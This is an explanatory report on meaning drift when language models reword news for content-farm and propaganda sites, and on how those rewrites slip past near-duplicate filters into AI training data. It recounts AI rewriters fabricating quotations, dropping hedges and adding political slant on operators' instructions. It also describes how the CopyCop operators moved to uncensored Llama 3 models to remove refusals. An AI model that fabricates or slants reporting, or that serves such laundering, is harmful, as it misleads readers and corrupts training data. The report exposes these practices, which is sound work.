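# Meaning drift in automated news rewriting and its effect on AI training data

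## How automated news rewriting works and how its output reaches training data

In automated news rewriting, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) rewords news stories that other people reported, so that a website can publish the result as its own. A rewriting pipeline is software that collects published articles, has the model reword them and posts the new versions with little or no human checking. AI content farms are sites that rely on such articles for advertising money or influence without disclosing this to readers. One researcher has found more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*).

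Rewording a news story can change a figure, turn "may" into "will", or drop the name of the person who made a claim. Such a change in a text's content or implications is meaning drift. It harms readers first, and it may also harm language models, because developers train them on text from the open web, where rewritten stories now appear alongside the original reporting.

### Copied and reworded news before AI

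Newspapers printed other people's reporting long before anyone automated the work. A news agency, or wire service, employs reporters and sells their stories, known as wire copy, to subscribing outlets, which may print them whole, cut them or rework them. The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters are the best-known agencies; in Britain the Press Association (PA) dominates domestic news. Syndication similarly licenses other material, such as columns or a partner network's reports. Papers with a common owner also share articles, and companies, ministries and universities send out press releases hoping that outlets will print them.

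*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sorted 150 pairs of near-identical articles from different outlets by the reason for the match. The pairs came from a sample in which nearly one article in five had a near-copy elsewhere. Agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, common ownership for 40, syndication for 22 and shared press releases for 8. Nearly all the rest were false matches on login pages and similar boilerplate. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked some of them blind. A copy chain is a set of reports that derive from one original. A reprint repeats the original nearly word for word, while a rewrite gives the same content in new wording.

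*A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) compared 2,207 domestic news items published in British newspapers in 2006 with agency copy and press releases. The items came from four quality dailies and the mid-market *Daily Mail*, which the researchers expected to rely least on ready-made text. Thirty percent of the stories repeated agency copy almost word for word and another 19 percent relied on it heavily, but only 1 percent credited an agency, and most carried a named journalist's byline. When press releases were included, 60 percent of stories came wholly or mainly from ready-made material. The true share is probably higher, because the study counted publicity material only where the researchers found evidence of it.

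Agency copy and publicity material also overlapped. Of 259 stories that seemed to consist entirely of publicity material, 47 percent closely matched agency copy, which suggests that the material passed from press offices to agencies to newspapers. Workload is the most likely explanation. A companion report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, found that the national press employed about as many journalists as it had twenty years earlier, but they produced three times as much copy. The journalist Nick Davies called the result churnalism.

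Newspapers often changed agency stories before printing them. *METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) lists some of the reasons, including limited space, the vocabulary a tabloid's readers expect, political bias and house style. The METER corpus (short for "measuring text reuse") contains 772 Press Association (PA) stories and 944 articles from nine British dailies that subscribed to the agency. Trained journalists judged that 300 of the newspaper articles derived wholly from PA copy, 438 partly and 206 not at all.

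One pair of sentences in the paper gives the flavour. In the agency's version a drink-driver "ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler". In a tabloid's, a "DRUNK driver" had "ploughed into the Queen Mother's limo". To measure how much of a newspaper text *B* comes from an agency text *A*, Clough and colleagues split both into n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, and compute the containment

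$$C_n(A,B)=\frac{|S_n(A)\cap S_n(B)|}{|S_n(B)|}$$

where $S_n(A)$ is the set of n-grams in *A*. The tabloid sentence shares 15 of its 19 single words with the agency's sentence, but only 6 of its 17 three-word runs. The same thing happened across 769 newspaper articles about court cases. Overlap in single words separated derived from independent articles better than overlap in longer runs, because journalists who rework a story rarely leave its phrases alone. Even the best combination of measures was a middling judge of the three categories, with an average F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms, and where 1 is perfect) of 0.664.

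### The rewriting pipeline, step by step

A rewriting pipeline automates the subeditor's part of this work, usually without the licence. Anyone who runs a site on WordPress, a widely used publishing system, can install one as a plugin. *AI RSS Rewriter* is a typical example, and its developer's description covers most of the pipeline's parts.

The plugin first collects articles by reading RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new articles that news sites publish for readers' apps. If a feed contains only a summary, the plugin extracts the full article. Other tools scrape, meaning they download pages and extract the text without needing a feed. wphobby's *Auto Robot* also collects social media posts, videos and images.

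The operator selects stories mainly by choosing the feeds, and a daily spending limit caps how many the pipeline processes. Some pipelines hardly select at all. Prism News, a Tel Aviv start-up that ran about 200 AI-written sites for a few months in 2026, published counterparts to eight of the ten stories that *digitalDrummer*, a specialist site on electronic drums, put out over five weeks. *digitalDrummer* made the count itself, and Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026) reported it.

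The software then inserts each article's title, text and category into a prompt, the instruction that the model receives, using a template the operator writes once. The model returns a new article, which the plugin's developer says costs one to five cents. Prism described a more elaborate version to Spin Class, saying its system gathered facts about a story from several sources and wrote a new article from scratch, often with "a different editorial angle". Prism offered this as evidence that it did not copy, but it is also an admission that the pipeline deliberately changed the framing, meaning what the article stressed and in which words.

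The plugin also generates search tags, a short description for search engines and an illustration, and a pipeline can just as easily produce a headline and an author's name. According to *Fake News* (Howard and La, 2026), Prism used the names of nearly 40 reporters who did not exist. Stories can also run under the names of real journalists. At least three journalists at centraljersey.com had stories on their author pages that they had not written, according to *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Deck, 2026).

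Once set up, a rewriting site can publish without anyone operating it. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a site that rewrote technology news with ChatGPT, and it posted 53 articles on one Monday in June 2024. Most of the work was a freelancer's two days of setup. Any revenue comes from ads shown to visitors who arrive through search engines and social networks, and Auto Robot's post template has a place for the ad code. Visitors are hard to attract. Prism conceded that many of its sites had virtually no readers because Google had not yet indexed them. One way around this is to buy a news site that already has an audience. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes owners who did this and claim 50 million page views a month.

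No step in this sequence requires anyone to compare the new article with the old one. Prism said it kept adding quality checks, but would not tell Spin Class how it verified its articles.

### Six forms of meaning drift

A short wire paragraph, invented for the purpose, is enough to show what such a comparison would look for.

> *This example is invented.* About 40 workers at the Pellworth cannery in Tarrow fell ill on Tuesday, the county health department said. Inspectors think an ammonia leak may have caused the illness and are still testing the air. Pellworth, which passed a safety inspection six months ago, has closed the plant and will pay staff in the meantime.

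| Form of drift | What changes | An invented rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A fact disappears | "Pellworth has closed the plant." |
| Addition | A fact appears that the source lacks | "About 40 workers, most of them on the night shift, fell ill on Tuesday, the county health department said." |
| Substitution | One fact replaces another | "About 40 workers fell ill on Thursday, the county health department said." |
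| Changed certainty | A claim becomes firmer or weaker | "An ammonia leak caused the illness, inspectors say." |
| Changed tone or framing | The facts stay, the emphasis moves | "Just six months after passing a safety inspection, the Pellworth cannery has shut with about 40 workers ill." |
| Lost attribution | The source of a claim disappears | "About 40 workers at the Pellworth cannery fell ill on Tuesday." |

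*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tests whether a rewrite strengthens a claim by looking for a situation that the source leaves open and the rewrite rules out. For example, "the leak may have caused the illness" leaves open that something else caused it, and "the leak caused the illness" rules that out. Kaliutau's own examples include changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" and "often" to "always". The test can be applied without knowing what really happened.

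Additions and substitutions also fail this test. So does lost attribution, because the health department could be wrong about the 40 workers and only the unattributed sentence rules that out. Omissions and weakened claims pass, because they rule out less than the source does. Catching them requires the reverse comparison, which looks for a situation that the source rules out but the rewrite allows, such as Pellworth not paying its staff. Neither comparison catches changes in framing. Every fact in the fifth row of the table comes from the wire paragraph, but the row will probably still leave a reader wondering about the inspectors.

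A real rewritten article can contain more than one form of drift. Allan Leibowitz, who runs *digitalDrummer*, told Spin Class that Prism's version of one of his articles ranked drum modules by speed using measurements from an outdated table, which is a substitution, and reached conclusions that he had not, which is an addition.

### How much people change

Human reporters do these things too. Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020), in *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, interviewed twelve researchers in human-computer interaction about press coverage of their work, and all of them had at least one complaint. In one case, a university wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder and then retracted the claim. A reporter called to check, was told the department had not funded the project, and published the claim anyway.

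The best-known figures on how often health news exaggerates research come from *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The study matched 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories that followed. One of its three analyses covered changes in certainty. It took studies that had found only a correlation and placed each text's main claim on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, wine "might increase" the risk is higher, and wine "increases cancer risk" is at the top. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its claim was higher on the scale than the journal article's.

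A third of the press releases exaggerated in this sense. The news stories also exaggerated in 81 percent of cases when the release did (95% confidence interval 70 to 93 percent), compared with 18 percent when it did not (9 to 27 percent).

The 18 percent is the nearest thing to a human baseline for rewriting, since it measures how often stories overstated the finding when the release had not. The 81 percent includes both exaggeration that newsrooms passed on and any they would have added themselves. Faithfulness is a limited standard because a rewriter that altered nothing would pass on every exaggeration in its source. Both figures come from an observational study of British health news, with only 34 exaggerated releases on the causal question that had led to any coverage, so they do not apply directly to wire stories about cannery workers. They also do not prove that the releases caused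 the overstatement, though the releases' wording is by far the simplest explanation.

### From web page to training corpus

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Much of it comes from the web, and rewritten articles enter it the same way as any other web page.

Rewritten news reaches training data through web crawls. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, downloads billions of web pages in a typical crawl and gives the archive away. Since 2016 it has also kept CC-News, a growing collection of articles from news sites. Developers of language models use both. The crawler respects robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to tell crawlers to stay out, and many large news publishers have done so since 2023. Content farms have little reason to block crawlers, so the archive can contain a rewritten version of a story but not the original.

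The next step is text extraction, in which a program strips out menus, advertisements and code and keeps what looks like the body of the article. It may also remove bylines, dates and links. Prism marked its invented reporters with a small clickable "AI" badge, the kind of page element that an extractor removes. Without the badge, nothing in the remaining text shows how the article was produced.

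Developers then filter for quality. Simple rules discard pages that are very short, repetitive or in the wrong language. Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page by its similarity to text they consider good. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained one to score pages resembling Wikipedia, books and other selected text above raw crawl pages. Rewritten news is grammatical and structured like a newspaper article, so it should score well. A wrong date or a missing "may" will not lower its score, because the classifier's only input is the page itself.

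The fourth step removes duplicates, and here rewriting makes a real difference. In near-duplicate detection, developers cut each page into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and compare two pages by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of pages among billions would take too long, so developers estimate the Jaccard similarity, *J*, with MinHash. A hash function turns every shingle into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals *J*, so repeating this with a few dozen hash functions gives a decent estimate from very little data. When the estimate passes a threshold, the developers keep one page and drop the other.

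With five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.6, the detector that Metales and colleagues built caught 92 percent of reprints that they had trimmed the way client papers trim wire copy. It caught none of the rewrites that three language models made of the same 200 articles. The rewrites' median similarity to the originals was between 0.04 and 0.06. The two sentences about the Queen Mother's car, for example, share only one of their 31 distinct five-word runs, which gives a similarity of 0.03. A journalist could also have evaded the detector by substituting synonyms, but not 53 times in a day.

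Finally, developers mix the surviving text with other sources in proportions they choose. In GPT-3's recipe, filtered Common Crawl text made up 60 percent of the mixture and Wikipedia 3 percent. The model still went through Wikipedia, which is much smaller, more than three times in training, while it saw less than half of the crawl text. Some developers now add synthetic rephrasing, which is web text reworded by a model to make better training data, so a news story may be rewritten a second time at this stage. The proportions determine how much influence a rewritten article has in training, and so how far such text could contribute to model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained, generation after generation, on the output of earlier ones. By this stage, a wire report that fifty papers reprinted will have been reduced to a copy or two, but one that fifty pipelines reworded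 may remain in fifty versions, each with its own drift.

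## Press investigations of commercial rewriting sites

Investigations of commercial rewriting often begin when someone finds their own work or name on an unfamiliar website. Reporters then compare the copies with the originals, count articles, look up the bylines and question the owner. Owners tend to start deleting pages once questioned, so screenshots and archived copies become the best remaining record.

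### Brown Brothers Media

The fullest account of a single company is Harrison Dupré and Christian's September 2026 investigation in Futurism, a technology news site. Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, founded Brown Brothers Media in the early 2020s and set up in Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap. The company at first published a limited number of sites, several of which the brothers had started themselves, and relied on gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and nearby countries. According to former insiders, it fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI.

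Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media*, found that the company also bought more sites as it automated more of the writing. Its purchases included *Space Daily*, the technology site *Silicon Canals*, and *VegOut*, which covered vegan food. AV Club's *Read This* quotes Maggie Ortlieb, who founded *VegOut* and ran it for about ten years before selling it, complaining that the buyers had made it "just another AI-written content website".

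The reporters counted many thousands of AI-generated articles published by the company each month. In 2025 the company claimed 50 million monthly page views, but this is much weaker evidence because the figure comes from the company itself and outsiders cannot check it without the sites' internal data. AV Club's summary of the investigation puts the network's traffic above that of NPR, the American public radio network, and close to that of *The Washington Post*.

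Most visitors seemed to come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers publications filling the top of Google News's personalised "For You" page with long, emotional headlines, often on several slightly different versions of the same story.

Futurism found that many of the writers were invented journalists and experts with fraudulent credentials, some with biographies that contradicted themselves. Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that the company had even invented a NASA engineer at *Space Daily*. A false byline can make readers more confident in an article without changing its text.

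The company admitted, to varying degrees, that it used AI to help with its writing. Futurism judged that much of the material was entirely machine-generated. The company deleted large amounts of content while the reporters were still asking questions. By 30 September, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared, it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

Futurism accused the company of plagiarism and of publishing fabricated reporting and first-hand accounts. Fabricated first-hand accounts have no source, so they are not examples of meaning drift. Two other American operations, Nota News and National Today, provide better evidence of articles that misstated a source.

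### Rewrites set beside their sources

Nota sells AI tools to newsrooms, including *The Boston Globe*. In September 2025 it launched 11 local news sites, in English and Spanish, for counties that it said lacked local coverage. The articles were supposed to draw on press releases, videos of council meetings and other public material. In March 2026 Tom Lappas, publisher of the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia, complained that Nota's site for his county carried "stolen" versions of the paper's stories. A reporter asked the company about this on a Friday, and all 11 sites were offline by the following Tuesday, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026).

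Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute, then searched the sites and found more than 70 stories that used other people's reporting, writing or photographs without credit. The uncredited work came from at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets, some of which were Nota customers.

Jorge Rodríguez, one of two part-time editors, said he googled the county, ran local news articles through Nota's tools, looked over the result and published it under his own name, using Google Translate for the Spanish version. The target was 10 to 15 stories a day, which he said was impossible with ordinary reporting. A former colleague, Dulce Ramos, used only official websites, public images and recordings of meetings, and produced 10 to 15 stories a week. Josh Brandau, Nota's chief executive, had put the cost of a story at under $10. Lappas said a properly reported story can cost hundreds or thousands of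 dollars.

Poynter's examples include several forms of meaning drift:

- In March 2026 a Nota site reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. It had done so two years earlier. The source was a television station's story from February 2024, and the lawmaker involved had since left office.
- Paraphrases appeared in quotation marks, as if someone had spoken those exact words. Nota's versions also put quotation marks around sentences that were not quotations in the original.
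- An article about a library's events turned the artist Georgia O'Keeffe into "Ga. O'Keeffe", presumably because the software treated her first name as the state and abbreviated it.

The day care story would be hard to catch by comparing its sentences with the source. Most of them could have matched exactly and still misled readers, because the new publication date made old news look current.

In another example, *The Kansas City Star* had explained why it was not naming "the students allegedly involved" in a fight. Nota's version kept the explanation, including the words "The Star", although it mentioned the newspaper nowhere else. Poynter printed the two sentences to show that stray name, but Nota had also dropped "allegedly", leaving "the students involved". In the terms of Kaliutau's test, the rewrite rules out a possibility that the source leaves open, namely that the students, whom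 no court had convicted of a violent crime, had not taken part.

Brandau blamed a "failure of contractor journalists to follow our editorial standards". Rodríguez apologised, but said the company had no written rules and had never told him to avoid local news stories. Brandau also said the sites were experiments that the public was never meant to see, and that each story got perhaps three to nine views. But Nota had announced the sites in a press release that listed all 11 addresses.

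National Today operated on a far larger scale. The public relations firm TOP Agency runs the site, which added dozens of local-sounding sections such as *Cleveland Today*. Harrison Dupré's team at Futurism examined a single day's articles in 2026 and stopped after finding more than 300 examples of plagiarism. Dave's Computer Tips' *AI Plagiarism Running Rife* retells some of the errors. In a story about the astronaut Reid Wiseman dedicating a lunar crater to his late wife, Carroll, the couple became John and Jane Doe. Iowa governor Kim Reynolds also became John Doe. These placeholders look more like a software fault than a misreading of the source. Another article had Pope Leo XIV saying that "Jesus probably would not be on board with that", a quotation the AI made up.

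Invented quotations are easiest to expose when the person quoted looks for them. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, set up an AI agent to sort Google Alerts for mentions of its work. Within about a week, the agent found several sites quoting the centre's director, Emily Bell, on the launch of Elon Musk's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. The launch was real, but Bell had not said any of the words attributed to her. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for sham local news, adds that another site gave statistics from Tow Center reports that do not exist.

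WinBuzzer, a technology site, similarly attributed invented quotations to the digital rights group EFF. Like Rodríguez, the writer responsible failed to catch the errors. He replied that he edited each article by hand and "must have relied too much" on AI.

### Known titles, new methods

The business news site Quartz, which the Canadian software company Redbrick bought in 2025, now relies mainly on one writer, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). On 8 October 2026 the writer, Cris Tolomia, published at least 52 articles on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, or about one every nine minutes over an eight-hour day. Waugh estimated the day's output at 20,000 words and found that the site's content consisted mostly of rewrites from other sources. An AI-text detector rated one feature as fully machine-written.

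Quartz has a different commercial reason for publishing rewrites than Brown Brothers. Referrals from Google and social media have been falling, and Waugh thinks this is because Redbrick cares more about the newsletters, which had over a million subscribers at the time of the sale and appear to contain original journalism. Cheap rewrites fill the website in the meantime. Unlike the invented engineer, Tolomia appears to be a real person with a background in digital marketing, although Quartz gives readers no biography or email address.

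Around Philadelphia, by contrast, the names of real journalists appeared on stories they did not write. Billy Penn, a local newsroom at the public broadcaster WHYY, spent months following the *Northeast Times*, the *Lower Bucks Times*, the *South Philly Review* and centraljersey.com. The author pages of the three centraljersey.com journalists also carried photographs of other people, according to Deck's summary of the findings. One of the three, Ken Downey Jr., works for WHYY, so his byline was presumably easy to check. False bylines do not prove that a machine wrote the stories, and Billy Penn's headline raised that possibility only as a question.

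Other buyers have done the same. Clickout Media, a search-marketing agency, took over the gaming sites *The Escapist*, *Videogamer* and *Esports Insider*. In February 2026 the network fired several staff and replaced them with AI writers that had fake photographs and biographies, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette. The practice began at least two years earlier. WIRED's Kate Knibbs investigated *The Hairpin*, a much-loved blog that closed and came back full of AI-generated articles. She traced it to an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran more than 2,000 such "zombie" sites, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

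### Two counts that disagree

The most cited count of such sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 AI content farms, more than double the number a year before, and was adding 300 to 500 a month (NewsGuard, 2026). At that pace the list would reach roughly 5,700 to 7,500 by early December 2026.

A site has to meet three criteria. A substantial portion of its content must be AI-produced, according to a detector made by the company Pangram Labs. The site must not clearly disclose this, and an average reader must be likely to assume that people wrote the articles. NewsGuard's analysts then review the results to remove human-written sites that the detector has wrongly flagged.

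None of the criteria for the list mention rewriting. A site that makes up its stories qualifies, but one that rewrites other people's reporting under a clear AI label does not. The list also includes 358 sites that NewsGuard links to a pro-Russian influence operation, so not all the sites on it are commercial.

The journalist Jean-Marc Manach compiled a list of more than 15,000 French-language sites, five times as long as NewsGuard's. He began searching in early 2024, when Google Alerts started pointing him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. Some of the articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others were AI paraphrases of French reporting. Jordaan published the total in July 2026, four months after NewsGuard's, but the delay explains little of the gap because four months at NewsGuard's fastest rate would add only 2,000 sites.

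The search method probably explains much more. According to Manach, fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites through large link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to raise their search rankings. That averages at least 25 sites per operator, so finding one site can lead to dozens of others. Knibbs's Serbian entrepreneur alone had a network two-thirds the size of NewsGuard's March list.

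Investigators can also trace an owner through advertising codes, the identifiers that tell an ad network whom to pay, because publishers tend to reuse them. Science Feedback's *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person* used these codes to connect one misinformation site with three others. Mapping networks this way produces a much longer list than testing each site against three criteria and having an analyst confirm it, though some of the extra entries may be sites that NewsGuard would reject. NewsGuard's number is best read as a minimum, and Manach's suggests that the true figure is much higher.

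NewsGuard also sells its list, directly and through ad-buying platforms such as The Trade Desk. A large, fast-growing problem helps sales, but the company would lose customers if it kept listing genuine newspapers. The growth rate it reports deserves more suspicion than its total. Doubling from about 1,500 sites in a year means adding about 125 a month, well below the rate it now reports. New sites may be appearing faster, or the automated detector may be finding sites that already existed, and the count does not show which.

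### What search and advertising companies did

In 2023, NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* reported that content farms were using AI to rewrite stories from *The New York Times* and other outlets. NewsGuard identified the farms by the stray chatbot text left in their articles. Grammarly's plagiarism checker performed poorly on the rewrites. NewsGuard emailed Google and OpenAI twice to say that the farms appeared to be using their tools, and reported that neither company replied.

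By 2024, Google had told 404 Media, for its article *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, that it ranked articles by quality, however they were produced, and treated automatically generated content as spam if its main purpose was to rank. Under that rule, a rewritten article is acceptable unless someone shows that it was made mainly to rank.

Soon after Futurism published its article on the rewriting site National Today, the site's local news section, which had more than 850,000 indexed pages, vanished from Google's search results. The rest of the site stayed in the results. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*, a case study by a search consultant, attributes the removal to a manual action (a penalty that Google's staff impose) for "scaled content abuse". In the consultant's spot checks, ChatGPT also stopped citing most of the removed pages, perhaps because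 it uses Google's index when it searches the web.

With Brown Brothers, Google at first gave Futurism a generic comment and took no lasting action that the reporters could see. That appeared to change after Futurism published its investigation. Press attention came first in both cases, but this is weak evidence that Google acts only under pressure, because penalties that no journalist has asked about are rarely reported.

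Removal from Google's index cuts off a site's visitors, and so its income, but leaves the pages online, where other crawlers can still collect them. Even if the owner deletes the pages, any copies already saved by a crawl will remain.

Advertisers act more slowly, partly because most do not choose the sites where their ads appear. In programmatic advertising, software auctions the space on a page while it loads, and the buyer usually bids for a type of reader. NewsGuard once found 141 major brands advertising on content farms and similar sites within two months. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship over the halftime performer. The story carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube. Ad-buying software can check a blocklist, such as NewsGuard's, before it bids, but advertisers have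 to choose to use one, and it works only for sites that someone has already found.

The operators also make money through social networks. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 Facebook pages that posted fabricated stories to readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Canadian advertisers were among those unknowingly funding the pages.

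### Why the cases give no error rate

Reporters investigated these sites because something had already gone wrong. A pipeline that credited its sources and reworded them accurately would attract no complaints, and so would be missing from the record. The counts also can't be used to calculate an error rate for any single operation. Poynter found copying in 70 stories but did not count how many misstated their source. National Today's 300 are also examples of plagiarism, and most of them may have been accurate.

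Reporters write about the errors that readers notice, such as an astronaut named John Doe or a law dated two years late. A finding changed from "may" to "will" makes a weaker news story, and readers cannot spot the change without comparing the rewrite with the original. Case reports therefore probably overstate how often rewriting produces absurdities and understate how often it shifts certainty or emphasis. Estimating either rate would require a sample of rewrites selected without reading them first, each paired with its source.

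## Forensic studies of propaganda sites that rewrite the press

Commercial rewriters rarely reveal the instructions they give their software. The operators of several pro-Russian propaganda sites have accidentally revealed theirs many times by publishing articles in which the model repeated its instructions or commented on them. These operators want the rewriting to change the meaning, and researchers can use the leaked instructions to decide which changes to look for.

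### DCWeekly and its Fox News rewrites

DCWeekly presented itself as a conservative Washington, D.C., newspaper. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) linked it to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. None of the site's seventeen listed journalists appears to exist.

DCWeekly's purpose was narrative laundering, which hides the origin of a false story by passing it through outlets that look more and more credible. In autumn 2023 a supposed former Cartier intern claimed in a video that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at the jeweller's New York shop. The woman lived in St Petersburg. Several African news sites reported the video, and DCWeekly then ran the story for American readers. Linvill and Warren found eleven more fabricated stories that took much the same route. To pass for a newspaper, DCWeekly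 also needed thousands of ordinary articles, which it took from other outlets.

At first DCWeekly copied articles word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit. An automatic find-and-replace put DCWeekly's name where the original outlet's had been, so Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, became "the founder of DCWeekly". On 20 September 2023 the site began publishing articles of about 200 words that matched no other text online but had the same facts and pictures as stories Fox News had published that day.

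Fewer than 1 percent of the new articles included the model's notes about its task. One note was that the article avoided any mention of Fox News, as instructed. Another identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3. Three ended with a "Score Explanation" that rated the story's importance at 75, so the operators were probably also using a model to choose stories. Several notes described the slant the operators wanted, which was hostile to Democrats, "big pharma" and American support for Ukraine, and friendly to Republicans and Donald Trump.

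Linvill and Warren were able to trace many rewrites to their sources and compare the two versions. Fox News had reported that Republicans blamed Senator John Fetterman for a change to the Senate's dress code. DCWeekly's version added that the rules seemed to apply only to some people and concluded, "Just another day in politics." On the first day of large-scale rewriting, the model applied the same cynicism to nonpolitical stories, and a weather report became "FOX Weather's Exploitative Coverage of Hurricane Lee: Profiting off Fear and Misery". Later, dozens of articles about the war between Israel and Hamas included mocking remarks about drug companies. At least once the model refused to add the slant, and its refusal was published with the article.

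These pairs are the most direct evidence of deliberate drift in the studies of propaganda sites, because each puts a rewrite beside its source. But Linvill and Warren picked them as striking examples, so the pairs don't show how often the slant appeared in the rewrites.

### What changed when the site began using AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), including Linvill and Warren, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They downloaded almost everything on DCWeekly before anyone publicly exposed the site, and analysed the 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023.

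After the switch to AI rewriting, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this with the busier part of the earlier period, because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch and using those months would have overstated the increase. They think the AI tools helped, though they can't rule out other changes they couldn't see. Savings on writing probably don't explain the increase, since the site had previously copied articles. More likely, rewriting let the operators use new sources. They could now take stories from Fox News, remove the signs of their origin and add the slant that articles copied from RT and The Gateway Pundit already had.

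To measure the range of topics, the researchers fitted a statistical model that divides each article among 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28}p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as the site covering a wider range of subjects. That reading is doubtful, because an average of this kind measures how mixed each article is. A site with 28 kinds of article, each on one topic, would score zero. A report from Gaza with a gibe at drug companies would score higher than the same report without it, so part of the rise may be drift.

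The second, more direct measure was a classifier's score for how well each article supported statements such as "The text mentions guns." Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 explains some of this, but the scores for guns and crime still rose when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The sources had changed too, so the increase could simply reflect what Fox News covers.

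The team then tested whether the new articles worked as propaganda. They showed 880 American adults articles about Russia's war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it, and asked how much they agreed with each article's main claim. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods. The estimated difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*p* = 0.513), so the true difference is unlikely to be larger than about 0.05.

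The survey therefore shows that AI rewrites performed about as well as partisan articles copied from other sites. No respondents read the original versions of the rewritten articles, so the survey cannot show what the rewriting added.

### CopyCop and its prompts

The BBC exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, and the operators responded by building more sites. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a network of twelve, with names such as *The Boston Times* and *London Crier*. The security company named the network CopyCop and connected it to DCWeekly through shared security certificates and a shared server that counted visitors. By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, excluding DCWeekly's. Most of the sites seemed to upload articles automatically, once an hour.

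More than 90 articles on *Great British Geopolitics* still contained the operators' prompt, an instruction to rewrite the article "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and to side with working-class French people. All of them used material from two French outlets, the Catholic daily *La Croix* and the broadcaster TV5Monde. Recorded Future thinks the operators wrote a separate prompt for each source. If so, every story taken from *La Croix* was rewritten with the same political instructions, whatever its subject.

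The network's operators registered 120 more sites in three days in May 2024, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The sites published altered versions of other outlets' articles within 24 hours of the originals, under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. The sites also contained fewer traces of AI, so the operators had probably learned to remove them. The traces that leaked therefore come disproportionately from times when the operators were careless.

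About 300 more sites followed in the first nine months of 2025, including 141 that posed as French news outlets, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). By then the operators had probably stopped using OpenAI's models and were running uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, on their own servers. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, reportedly helped to pay for the servers. Uncensored models have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. An earlier refusal had kept the slant out of a DCWeekly article.

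Several pieces of circumstantial evidence support the change. A leaked note gave the model's training cutoff as January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff of a Llama 3 model. Footage from a French television interview with Dougan showed a script that controls Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Dougan had also told a meeting in Moscow that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". Recorded Future suggests that uncensoring a model can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why stray notes kept appearing.

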